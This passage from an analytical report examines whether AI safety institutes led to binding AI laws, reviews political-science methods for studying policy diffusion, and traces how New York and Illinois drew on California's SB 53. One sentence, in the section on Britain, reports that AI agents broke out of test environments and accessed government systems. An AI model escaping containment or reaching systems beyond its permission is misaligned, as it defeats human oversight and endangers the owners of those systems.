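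Expertise is also hard to build quickly. A government that waited for a law before hiring specialists would have to compete with AI companies for staff while its new duties were in force. The British institute has recruited technical experts for lower salaries than companies pay. If Parliament gave it legal powers, it could probably use them sooner than a new regulator could.

In Britain, ministers and members of Parliament have recently used the AI safety institute's work to argue for more oversight of developers. This doesn't fit well with the concern that an institute makes a government look more prepared than it is. The concern is still plausible, because ministers can point to an institute when critics ask for regulation, and its good relations with developers may give both sides a reason to avoid legal duties.

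### Did binding duties follow?

If institutes make legislation more likely, members should later pass binding duties for frontier developers, and the institute should have some traceable part in them. Three of the ten members have such duties: the EU, France (as an EU member) and South Korea. The timing of these duties doesn't fit that explanation, though three in ten might otherwise seem a fair success rate for a young network.

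The EU proposed its AI Act in 2021 and agreed its main terms in December 2023, a month after Britain and the United States announced their institutes. The EU created its AI Office largely to carry out the Act, and France's institute opened after the Act had passed. South Korea's legislature passed its AI Basic Act a month after the country's institute opened, and the act gave the institute a legal basis. A month is too short for a new institute to have had much influence on a law that legislators had been debating for years.

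Japan passed an AI law in 2025, but it has no penalties for companies. The United States has no federal frontier AI law, although three states have their own. The closest link between the American institute and state legislation is a California bill that would have required developers to consider the institute's guidance, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. There is no sign of a comparable national law in Canada, Australia, Singapore or Kenya.

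China, by contrast, introduced binding rules for public generative AI services in August 2023, before any country had an AI safety institute. So a country can regulate AI without an institute, and the ten members' record gives little reason to think that having one is enough to lead to regulation. However, most of the institutes are less than three years old, and laws often take longer than that.

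Britain is the best place to look for an institute's influence on law, because its institute was the first and is the strongest. There are several traceable links between the two. Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI until the end of September 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) says she helped shape the government's approach to advanced AI. In October, Narayan told Parliament that the institute's work had shown why independent scrutiny matters and that the government couldn't rely solely on companies to assess their own risks.

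A week later, the government proposed a change to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes the change as a broad power to inspect AI companies, test their systems and require them to run tests, with sanctions for those that refuse. It would reach developers through the essential services that use their models, such as energy companies. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* adds that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow, so the change would not create detailed duties immediately.

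Smith opposes the clause, arguing that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and shouldn't delay them. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. The difference between Britain and the EU is some evidence that stricter rules slow releases. But Britain had no frontier AI law, so something else must explain its 7%, and we can't tell from these figures how much delay the new clause would add.

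In November, a committee of British MPs concluded that voluntary cooperation was not enough. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises the institute's expertise but points out that it is not a regulator. Cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or be told about an incident. It also doesn't settle what happens if the institute thinks a model is dangerous and the developer disagrees. The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's framework, including the lack of legal powers to access models or stop their release.

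It is harder to say how much the institute caused this change of direction. In the preceding months, AI agents had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems, and ministers might have proposed new powers after such incidents even without an institute. The interruption in September also showed ministers how fragile voluntary access was. The institute probably made the proposals better informed, and its expertise makes them more practical, but their timing fits a response to events at least as well as it fits the institute's influence.

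The secondary legislation could provide better evidence of the institute's influence. If it adopts the institute's test methods or definitions of dangerous capabilities, the institute will clearly have helped shape a binding duty. If the wording comes mostly from existing cybersecurity rules or the EU AI Act, the institute will have had much less influence.

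## How do diffusion models separate learning, emulation and competition?

It is hard to show from a single case, such as Britain's institute and its new bill, that an earlier decision caused a later one. Political scientists therefore usually compare many governments over many years, using statistical models to estimate whether earlier adoptions elsewhere raise a government's chance of adopting a policy.

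Diffusion models are fairly good at finding patterns that suggest influence, though they can misclassify independent decisions as influence. They are much worse at separating learning, emulation and competition, because all three usually make a government more likely to adopt a policy after nearby or similar governments have adopted it.

### The yearly chance of adopting a lottery

The standard method is the event history model, which estimates the chance that a government yet to adopt a policy will do so in a given period. *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations* (Berry and Berry, 1990) applied it to modern US state lotteries, which began in New Hampshire in 1964 and existed in 27 states by 1986. The paper put a state's own traits and its neighbours' influence into one equation, whereas earlier researchers had mostly tested them separately.

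The data have one row for each state in each year it could still adopt the policy. New York adopted its lottery in 1967, so it has four rows, with a 0 for each year from 1964 to 1966 and a 1 for 1967. It has no rows after that because it can't adopt the same policy twice. The 48 mainland states produced about 900 rows, and 3% of them contained an adoption.

In simplified symbols, the model is

P = Φ(a + b × X + c × N)

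P is the chance that a state adopts the policy in a given year if it hasn't already. X stands for the state's traits, each with its own weight b, and N is the number of neighbouring states that adopted in earlier years. The researcher estimates a, b and c from the data. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the score in brackets into a probability. A score of 0 gives 50%, and −2 gives about 2%.

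For lotteries, Berry and Berry's estimates give this score:

−4.62 + 0.79 × E + 0.56 × M + 0.023 × I − 1.82 × F − 0.035 × R + 0.25 × N

E is 1 in a year when the state elects a governor and 0 otherwise. M is 1 in the middle years of a term, which are neither an election year nor the year after one. I is income per person, F is the state's budget surplus as a share of its spending, and R is the percentage of residents who belong to fundamentalist churches, many of which oppose gambling.

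A state has a score of −2.22 and a 1.3% chance of adopting a lottery in an election year if it has average income (89.5 on Berry and Berry's scale), a deficit of 9%, a fundamentalist population of 17.6% and no neighbours with lotteries. Each neighbour with a lottery adds 0.25 to the score.

| Neighbours with a lottery | Chance in an election year | Chance in the year after | Chance over a four-year term |
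|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3% | 0.1% | 3% |
| 2 | 4.2% | 0.6% | 10% |
| 4 | 11.0% | 2.2% | 25% |

The last column combines the four yearly chances, assuming nothing else changes during the term. Even with four neighbours, the state will probably still have no lottery when the term ends.

Neighbours seem to matter more in election years, which Berry and Berry take as support for a theory that outside influence works best when politicians already have a motive to act. This support is weaker than it looks. The model adds the effects into a score, then converts the score into a probability using a curve that is very flat at low scores. An election year moves the score up to where the curve is steeper, so any other variable that raised the score would also seem to matter more in that year.

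The model can still prove its makers wrong. Berry and Berry expected states where one party controlled the whole government to adopt lotteries more easily, but those states were less likely to adopt them. (The equation above leaves party control out.)

The weight of 0.25 on neighbours is the evidence of diffusion, but Berry and Berry give several reasons why it might be positive. A neighbour's lottery shows how much money a lottery raises (learning) and draws a state's residents across the border to buy tickets (competition). Voters may simply want what the next state has, and politicians can point to the neighbour to defend their decision. Lutter's later study, *The adoption of lotteries in the United States, 1964 - 2007*, found that regional competition and the growing social acceptance of lotteries both contributed to adoption.

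Counting only neighbours also misses long-distance influence. Desmarais and colleagues (2014) point out that policies can spread between states on opposite coasts.

### Copying programmes that worked

To test for learning, researchers must check whether states copy successful policies more often than failed ones. Volden (2006) tested this in *States as Policy Laboratories* for children's health insurance programmes, using changes that states made between 1998 and 2001.

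His method is called dyadic because each row of data describes a pair of states in a given year, one as the possible copier and the other as the possible source. Every pair appears twice, with the roles swapped, so 50 states give 2,450 rows a year. The score has three groups of variables: the copier's traits, the source's traits, and the relationship between the two, such as whether they have similar budgets. The source's traits include the success of its programme. If that variable has a positive weight, states tend to move towards programmes that worked.

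In *Empirical Modeling of Policy Diffusion in Federal States*, Gilardi and Füglister (2008) enter a 1 in the outcome column if the copier adopts a policy that the source had the year before. In their invented example, the Swiss canton of Zurich switches from policy 1 to policy 2 in 2002. Geneva and Bern already had policy 2 in 2001, while Schwyz had policy 1. Zurich therefore gets a 1 when paired with Geneva or Bern and a 0 when paired with Schwyz.

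The outcome records only that Zurich's policy became more like those of Geneva and Bern, and Zurich may never have looked at either. Researchers use the model to look for a pattern across many such changes. In Volden's data, about 10% of rows recorded such a change. States were more likely to move towards successful programmes, and towards those of states with similar politics, populations and budgets. Evidence of success mattered more when a change would cut costs than when it would raise them. It also mattered more when legislatures made the decision than when administrative agencies did.

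This is some of the best evidence that governments learn from one another, but the method has two weaknesses that would be serious in a study of AI laws. First, one decision can produce several 1s in the data, as Zurich's did, so there are fewer independent decisions than rows. Researchers can partly correct for this by widening their margins of error.

The other weakness is what Gilardi and Füglister call "imitation bias". Suppose states are choosing whether to require AI incident reports, and nobody ever repeals the requirement. A state without it can only become more like the states that have it. If those states happen to be rich, the results will look as if governments prefer to copy rich states, even if each one decided alone. Gilardi and Füglister recommend the political scientist Frederick Boehmke's fix, which is to drop every pair of states that already have the same policy. Volden's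 study was less exposed to the problem because the insurance programmes had several parts and states were not all moving in one direction.

### What would reveal each mechanism

Learning is the easiest mechanism to define a test for, but the test needs a measure of success. Gilardi and Füglister built one for health insurance subsidies in Switzerland's 26 cantons. They predicted how generous each canton's subsidies should be, given its insurance premiums, its use of federal money and the share of residents it helped. A canton counted as successful if it did better than predicted. Nobody has a comparable measure for AI safety laws.

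How governments respond to policy failures can also be evidence of learning. The Batten School's *New Research Confirms States’ Likelihood to Learn From One Another’s Failures* reports that states were more likely to abandon a policy early if similar programmes had failed elsewhere, but only if they had highly professional legislatures. It is hard to explain this pattern by a wish to look modern.

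Even so, a link between a policy's success and its adoption elsewhere doesn't prove that governments learned from its effects. They may be emulating states they already admire, which happen to have successful programmes. They may also be learning which policies win votes. A 2010 study by Gilardi found that governments sometimes copied a policy more readily when it had helped the politicians behind it win re-election.

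To identify emulation, researchers would look for governments that follow prestigious or similar governments regardless of the policy's results, preferably with records of officials citing prestige or similarity as their reason. Emulation is hard to distinguish because similar governments often have similar problems. A busy official may also look first at a government she trusts and then check how its policy worked, which would be learning.

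Competition should depend on who a government's rivals are and what they could take from it. Shipan and Volden describe two studies that isolate it. One, on lotteries and welfare benefits, used maps to separate people who lived near state borders, and could easily cross them, from everyone else. A state can learn from any other state, but it competes mostly for people near its borders. The other study, on casino agreements between states and Native American tribes, found that learning and competition both helped explain a state's first agreement, but only competition explained later ones, presumably because the state could by then learn from its own experience.

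Borders are less useful for studying AI policy, since a developer can sell a model in every state from one office. A researcher would need to know which governments compete for the same AI companies and whether those companies could realistically move. A company's threat to leave would also be ambiguous evidence, because it may be lobbying both governments.

If coercion causes a policy change, the change should follow a threat and be most likely among the governments with the most to lose. But a government may have been planning to scale back its policy anyway, as Colorado's legislators were before the federal lawsuit.

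Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher decides what officials are told. *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion* reports experiments that offered local officials more information about other cities' policies on zoning and home foreclosures. Officials ideologically inclined against a policy were less willing to learn about it, but were more willing if the description stressed that it had succeeded or that members of their own party had adopted it. But the experiments measured interest in a policy, which is several steps short of adopting it.

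### One indicator, several mechanisms

In practice, researchers have often used whatever data they could get. *Problems (and solutions) in the measurement of policy diffusion mechanisms* (Maggetti and Gilardi, 2016) reviewed 114 articles published between 1990 and 2012. Some tested more than one mechanism, which gave 152 tests in all. Maggetti and Gilardi classified the mechanism in each test by their own definitions, which didn't always match the researchers' labels, and recorded which of six indicators the researchers had used to measure it.

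| Indicator | Mechanism it could fit |
|---|---|
| Distance or a shared border | Any of the three |
| Membership of the same organisation | Learning or emulation |
| Success of the policy elsewhere | Learning |
| Similar position in a network, such as trade | Competition or emulation |
| Number of earlier adopters | Mostly emulation |
| Trade between the governments | Competition, or just close contact |

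They found that researchers used the same indicator for different mechanisms and different indicators for the same mechanism. The choices followed no clear pattern, and they were especially varied in studies of emulation. Two papers might therefore both report that emulation spread a policy when one had measured shared membership and the other had counted earlier adopters. Adding up such findings would tell us little about emulation. (Maggetti and Gilardi left out coercion, which they don't regard as diffusion.)

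The two easiest things to measure in AI policy are membership in the international network of AI safety institutes and the number of countries with an AI law. Either could reflect learning or emulation. Network members might learn from each other's test results, or they might emulate each other because they feel that a serious member ought to have certain rules.

### Smoking bans in 675 cities

Shipan and Volden came closer than most to separating the mechanisms. They gave each one its own measure and tested them all together, using restrictions on smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, and young people's access to tobacco.

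| Mechanism | Measure | Change in a city's odds of adopting, each mechanism tested alone |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Share of the state's population in cities with the restriction | 49% higher if the share rises by ten percentage points |
| Competition | Population of nearby cities without the restriction, relative to the city's own | 14% lower with three such cities of equal size |
| Emulation | Whether the nearest bigger city has the restriction | Three times as high |
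| Coercion | Whether the state has a similar law, and whether it bars local ones | 26% lower with a state law; a further 94% lower if the state bars local laws |

When Shipan and Volden tested all four mechanisms together, the estimated effects fell by about a fifth for learning, a quarter for competition and more than half for emulation. Having a bigger neighbour with the restriction now raised a city's odds of adopting it by a factor of about 1.6, rather than three. Much of what had looked like emulation seems to have been learning, including learning from the bigger neighbour. A study that tests only one mechanism can therefore easily attribute another's effect to it.

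Shipan and Volden also used timing to check their interpretation. They reasoned that a city that wants to look like its neighbour will act quickly or not at all, while a lesson or a competitive threat lasts. When they repeated the test using what other cities had done two years earlier, the effect of emulation fell by nearly half, while the effects of learning and competition each fell by less than a quarter. This fits their interpretation, but the check assumes that emulation is fast.

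City size also made a difference. Larger cities learned more from others, worried less about losing customers and were less likely to imitate.

The weakest part of the study is its measure of learning, which is a count of earlier adopters weighted by population. Maggetti and Gilardi associate that kind of count more with emulation. Shipan and Volden defend it by arguing that smoking restrictions worked and cities rarely repealed them, so more adoptions meant more chances to see a success. They accept that it would be harder to tell what cities were learning if the evidence of success were limited. Most AI safety laws are too new to have results, so the same defence would not be available for a model that measured learning by the number of states with frontier AI laws.

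The 94% figure suggests that preemption can stop local laws almost completely, but advance warning of it can lead local governments to pass more of them. When North Carolina decided to bar local smoking rules, it gave cities and counties three more months to pass their own. They passed 89, compared with 16 in all the years before.

### From neighbours to parties

Lotteries and smoking bans may not be typical, so other researchers have looked for patterns across hundreds of policies. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, studied 602 policies that the 48 mainland states adopted between the 1950s and 2020. They narrowed the sample from 733 in their 2022 draft to laws in 20 common areas, such as education, guns and taxes, to check whether a change in the mix of laws explained their results.

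They used a version of the event history model that measures how similar a state is to earlier adopters in location, population and politics. From the 1950s to the 1990s, location was the best predictor, as states tended to adopt what nearby states had adopted. After 2000, location still mattered, but politics became by far the strongest predictor, especially whether the same party controlled the state's government and those of earlier adopters. Policies with up to 20 adopters also spread faster than before.

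Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, shows the change. A state's voting record did not predict how soon it joined the original programme in the 1960s, but predicted very accurately when it would accept the expansion of the 2010s. This was true even though the federal government paid nearly all the cost of the expansion and Republican states had more people who stood to benefit.

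Voters' opinions don't seem to explain the new role of party. When DellaVigna and Kim allowed for survey evidence on voters' views and for migration between states, the effects of location and population shrank by nearly half, but the effect of party control hardly changed. They note that Daniel Mallinson, who has studied 556 state policies and carried out a meta-analysis of the field, also found signs of growing polarisation.

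These findings would make party control a sensible first guess about where an AI law will go next, but they don't identify a mechanism. DellaVigna and Kim say the earlier pattern fits learning, competition or simply similar circumstances, since all three can link nearby states. The newer pattern is just as hard to interpret, because Democratic states might trust evidence from other Democratic states, want to look like them, or get their bills from the same campaign groups. The data contain adoption dates but not the laws' text, and for most policies DellaVigna and Kim couldn't observe whether they worked.

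DellaVigna and Kim compared effective and ineffective policies within the smaller group that economists had evaluated. Party politics came to play a larger role in the spread of both. This is some evidence against the idea that good policies spread because they work, though it doesn't rule out learning within each party.

### States that act alone

It is also possible that the states did not influence one another at all. *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (Volden, Ting and Carpenter, 2008) argues that much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have arisen from governments solving their own problems independently.

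In a hypothetical example, ten northern states have a problem that gives each a 20% chance of passing a certain law every year. Ten southern states barely have the problem, and each has a 2% chance. The states don't influence each other. After three years, about half of the northern states have the law, compared with 6% of the southern ones. Among the states still without it, those in the north now have many neighbours with the law and are ten times as likely to adopt it in the fourth year as those in the south. An event history model would find a strong neighbour effect where none exists, unless it also included a measure of the problem.

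Berry and Berry included income, religion and budgets in their equation partly to prevent this mistake, but researchers can only control for what has been measured. Public alarm about AI is difficult to measure state by state, and so is the private view of a committee chair who can kill a bill. Adam (2015) used a simulation to compare governments that act independently with governments that learn from one another, and to examine the risk of seeing diffusion that isn't there.

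The same objection applies to party control. If Democrats everywhere like a policy and Republicans everywhere dislike it, Democratic states will adopt it one after another without copying each other. DellaVigna and Kim's evidence fits this account. They find that since 2000, when one party has gained full control of a divided state government, the state has become more likely to pass laws that party favours, with no change for bipartisan laws. This shows that a state's own politics matter, but the state need not have been following anyone. DellaVigna and Kim warn that their findings mostly describe patterns and don't establish causes.

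### 385 AI bills

The most direct study of why some states take up AI policy covers only states' own traits. Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, examined 385 AI bills for the Brookings Institution, a think tank. They grouped the bills by whether they protect individuals, deal with trust in information (as deepfake rules do), or set up wider systems of governance.

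They then used qualitative comparative analysis, which identifies combinations of conditions that go with an outcome, whereas an event history model gives each condition a separate weight. The conditions were the age of the population, income per person, poverty, the governor's party and the party voters lean towards.

States tended to have many AI bills if they had a young population that leaned Democratic, or high incomes and a Democratic governor. Six states, including California, New York and Illinois, met both conditions. States tended to have few bills if their voters leaned Republican, or if they had an older population and either low incomes or a Republican governor. Denford and colleagues conclude that some states lack the money or expertise to make AI policy, while conservative states may have the capacity but not want to use it.

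The barriers are plausible, but the article doesn't mention adjusting for how many bills each legislature introduces on other subjects, and New York's legislators introduce a great many. The total of 385 is also far below the other trackers' counts for 2025, so the sample may be missing more bills from some states than from others. The article gives the period covered as the 2025 session in one place and as January 2023 to October 2025 in another.

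The same team's follow-up, *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (2026), found different results at the next stage, passage. The combination of high incomes and Democratic-leaning voters was one of those associated with bills not passing. Denford and colleagues suggest that powerful technology companies in those states may slow the bills down, though they call this speculation. Governance bills passed most often (44 of 114), perhaps because they often concern how the state runs itself and few people object.

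Ideology looks like a weaker barrier to some kinds of law than to others. By Babwah Brennen's count, most states that enacted companion chatbot laws in the first half of 2026 were Republican. A conservative legislature may well reject general rules for AI and still want to protect children from chatbots.

Neither Brookings study tests whether states influence each other, because neither includes what other states had already done. California and New York might produce similar bills because both are rich and Democratic, because one copied the other, or for both reasons, and the Brookings results would look the same in each case. DellaVigna and Kim found no sign that states with more resources were more likely to originate new policies. Their study covers enacted laws on many subjects, so both findings can be right, but a state's resources may better explain how many AI bills it introduces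 than whether it leads on policy.

### When only a few governments have acted

Suppose a researcher applied Berry and Berry's method to frontier AI laws. California and New York enacted theirs in 2025, and Illinois followed in 2026. Fifty states could have adopted in the first year and 48 in the second, so the data would have 98 rows and three adoptions. The adoption rate, about 3%, is the same as for lotteries, but the lottery study had nine times as many adoptions. Three adoptions are far too few to estimate the weights of six or seven variables.

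The neighbour variable would be useless because California, New York and Illinois don't border one another, so each had no neighbours with a frontier AI law when it acted. The yearly data would also hide the order of events. California's governor signed in September 2025 and New York's in December, but the model counts only adoptions from earlier years, so New York would appear to have had no earlier adopter to follow. Shorter periods would fix that, such as the weekly periods DellaVigna and Kim's 2022 draft used to study 77 state policies on Covid-19.

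Changing the study period would not solve the problem of party control. Democrats control the government in all three states that have passed such a law. When a variable predicts the outcome perfectly, the usual calculation can't produce a sensible weight for it. Researchers can get an answer by adding assumptions, but with only three adoptions the answer would depend heavily on those assumptions.

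A dyadic model would have even less data. When Illinois acted, only California and New York could have been its sources. Both are large, rich and Democratic, so the model couldn't show which of these traits, if any, made a state more likely to be copied. It couldn't test for learning either, because neither law had been in force long enough to be judged a success or a failure.

Companion chatbot laws are a better subject because many more states, both Republican and Democratic, have enacted them. With that many cases, a simple model could test one or two variables, such as whether a state was more likely to adopt a law if it bordered an earlier adopter or shared its party. But even if the model found such an effect, researchers couldn't separate learning from emulation without some measure of what the first laws had achieved.

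When there are very few adoptions, it makes more sense to study each one closely. In their study of state lotteries, Berry and Berry considered asking officials which states they had looked to, but decided against it because the adoptions were spread over decades and many of the officials had left or could no longer be relied on to remember. Researchers can still interview most of the people who drafted and negotiated frontier AI laws, and can compare their drafts line by line.

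## Did New York and Illinois copy California's frontier AI law?

Yes, a line-by-line comparison shows that both states copied a good deal of California's SB 53, but New York did so only after its legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act. That bill passed more than three months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53 and shared little wording with it. Governor Kathy Hochul then approved the act on condition that legislators bring it closer to SB 53. In 2026, Illinois legislators combined parts of both laws and added yearly outside audits, which earlier bills in California and New York had also contained.

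Shared wording is strong evidence of copying but weak evidence of anyone's reasons for it.

### How researchers measure text reuse

Text reuse is wording shared between legal texts, which researchers treat as a sign that one drew on the other or that both drew on a common source. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025) examines text reuse in 1,804 AI bills that members of Congress and state legislators introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. The researchers worked at Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group.

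They compared these bills with three model bills. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, an advocacy group, published one. Workday, a human resources software company, reportedly wrote and promoted another. The third came from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which writes conservative model laws for state legislators.

Their software split each text into sentences and ignored any with fewer than ten words. It then scored how closely each sentence in a model bill matched the wording of a real bill, based on the number of characters someone would have to insert or delete to turn one into the other. In its basic form, the score is

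similarity = 1 − (insertions + deletions) / (characters in both sentences combined)

A sentence counted as a match if it scored at least 80%. A bill counted as highly similar if it matched at least ten of the model bill's sentences.

| Model bill | Similar bills in 2023 | In 2024 | In 2025, to mid-April | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
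| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

These 25 matches are about 1.4% of the sample, which is best read as a minimum for how often legislators copy AI bills. Pham and colleagues tested only three templates and didn't compare every bill with every other bill. They also cut the longest bills down to the passages around AI keywords, so they may have missed copying elsewhere in those bills.

The method did find a link that was already known. *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026) explains that a bill in Congress, the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, was acknowledged to be based on the Lawyers' Committee template. The software showed that the bill followed the template almost sentence by sentence, except for a section on data security that the bill's drafters left out.

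The results also depend on the cut-off of ten matching sentences. Journalists had linked Workday's template to six state bills. One of these, from Connecticut, fell below the cut-off, while an Oklahoma bill that the journalists had not listed met it.

*U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) compares the AI guidance that education departments in 35 states and Puerto Rico have published for schools with guidance from TeachAI, a non-profit initiative. It reports 6,239 shared phrases of ten words. These phrases overlap, so one copied 30-word sentence would count as 21 of them. The copying was still substantial, as Wyoming's officials used TeachAI's template word for word, and officials in West Virginia and Utah adapted it.

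Memon and colleagues also counted 61 cases in which one state's document cited another state's work. The citing officials said in only eight cases that they had taken something specific, such as a policy template. The other 53 citations mostly pointed readers to further material. Counting citations alone would have overstated how much states built on each other's work and missed most of what they took from TeachAI.

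### What shared wording can hide

Officials in Wyoming and Utah both used TeachAI's text, and they could have done so without reading each other's documents. But because the states share a border, a researcher who compared only those two documents might conclude that one state had copied the other. This is Galton's problem again, and comparing texts can solve it only if the sample includes the common source.

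Similarity also doesn't show who copied whom. The Lawyers' Committee released its model bill in December 2023, yet four bills from that year matched it. Legislators probably introduced at least some of these before the model bill existed, so the Committee may have borrowed from them. But Pham and colleagues used the latest version of each bill, so legislators could also have added the matching text after the model bill came out.

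A legislator can copy the idea of incident reporting from another state but write the duty in new words, leaving no matching text. A few changed words can also matter a great deal without lowering the score much. Replacing "15 days" with "72 hours" in a 200-character sentence takes only 11 character insertions and deletions. The score would still be about 97%, but developers would have a fifth of the time to report.

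Dates, official statements and drafting mistakes therefore help to trace the origins of the frontier AI laws, as does the amount of shared text.

### From a vetoed bill to SB 53

California legislators passed their first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to produce and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors every year and report incidents within 72 hours. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm".

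Newsom vetoed it that September. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by the technology industry association CCIA, attributes the veto to concerns that the bill was too broad and did not focus properly on risk. Newsom then asked a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, for advice, which they published as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

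SB 53 followed from that advice, and its opening section cites the experts' report and endorses their principles. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an official analysis, lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Legislators weakened the bill before its final passage. Among other changes, they cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Legislature. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter version of the new law.

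The table compares the two California bills with New York's original and amended acts and Illinois's SB 315. "Large developers" in the last three columns are those with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model above the computing threshold.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | SB 53 (signed September 2025) | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | SB 315 (signed July 2026) |
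|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of covered models | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing for training | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers |
| Computing threshold | Over 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million, plus some smaller models derived from these | Over 10²⁶ calculations | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
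| Revenue threshold | None | None | $500 million a year | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Definition of catastrophe | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
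| Ban on releasing models that are too risky | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| Yearly outside audits | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of computing for training, then 30% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

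The first two columns resemble each other, as do the last three. New York's legislators started from a bill close to the one Newsom had vetoed, and their final law resembles the one he signed.

### New York's two texts

New York State Senator Andrew Gounardes announced on 12 June 2025, in *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, that the Senate had passed his bill. SB 53 was still before California's legislature. In September, Stateline's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025) still described the two bills as competing to be enacted first.

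The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version legislators passed in June, shares several terms with SB 1047, including "critical harm" and "safety and security protocol". Both bills also start a 72-hour reporting deadline when a developer learns facts that give it a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

The June text and SB 53 share at least one nearly identical sentence, which defines a "model weight" as a number that training adjusts and that helps turn a model's inputs into outputs. The definition was already in SB 1047, so the match doesn't show that either state copied the other in 2025. A researcher who left SB 1047 out of the sample because it never became law would miss this common source.

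Hochul signed the act on 19 December with significant changes that brought it closer to California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. She objected in her memo that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A New York governor can sign a bill after agreeing on changes that legislators then pass separately. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* describes the changes to this act as a condition of Hochul's approval.

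She signed the changes on 27 March 2026. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals and replaces the June version. It uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and requires frameworks to cover the same ten topics in the same order. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' frameworks and transparency reports as identical, though New York asks developers to describe their practices "in detail" and California doesn't.

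New York kept the 72-hour deadline and higher fines for repeat violations. It also created an office within its financial regulator to administer the law and gave it the power to make rules. Large developers must register their ownership and contact details with the office and share its costs. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York's legislature had decided to regulate frontier developers by June 2025, but most of the law's wording dates from December, after California adopted its law. A count of laws would date New York's adoption to December, and a diffusion model that used only that date would overstate California's influence.

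### What Illinois took, changed and added

Illinois's copying is easier to date. A senator filed SB 315 in January 2025 as a placeholder with no real content. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the first substantive amendment on 11 May 2026. The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it 110 to 0 six days later. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. A program that relied on introduction dates would place Illinois's bill before New York's, which legislators introduced in March 2025.

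The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes the state's bill as modelled after the laws in California and New York. The statutes show which parts came from which state.

| Part of SB 315 | Closest earlier wording | What Illinois changed |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of catastrophic risk | California, 2025 | Nothing important |
| Ten topics for safety frameworks | California, 2025 | Delayed the start to 2028 |
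| Transparency reports on new models | California, 2025 | Required summaries that software can read |
| Whistleblower protection | California, 2025 | Let employees report to the state's emergency agency too |
| Deadline and required contents of incident reports | New York, June 2025 | Applied them to California's list of incidents |
| Registration and fees | New York, 2026 | Required renewal every year instead of every two years |
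| Fines | New York, 2026 | Added a penalty for missing an audit |
| Yearly outside audits | Earlier bills in all three states | Made them law |

Small differences in wording help identify the source. California's law requires a framework to describe how a developer "approaches" each topic, while New York's amended act uses "handles". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the final text of SB 315, also uses "approaches", so its drafters probably worked from California's version of that section.

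The drafting mistakes are even better evidence, because two groups of drafters are very unlikely to have made the same two mistakes independently. New York's act sets penalties for operating a "large frontier model" without registering, but it defines only "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". Illinois's registration section uses the same undefined term in the same place. Both sections also start calling the developer the "owner" partway through a clause about its shareholders.

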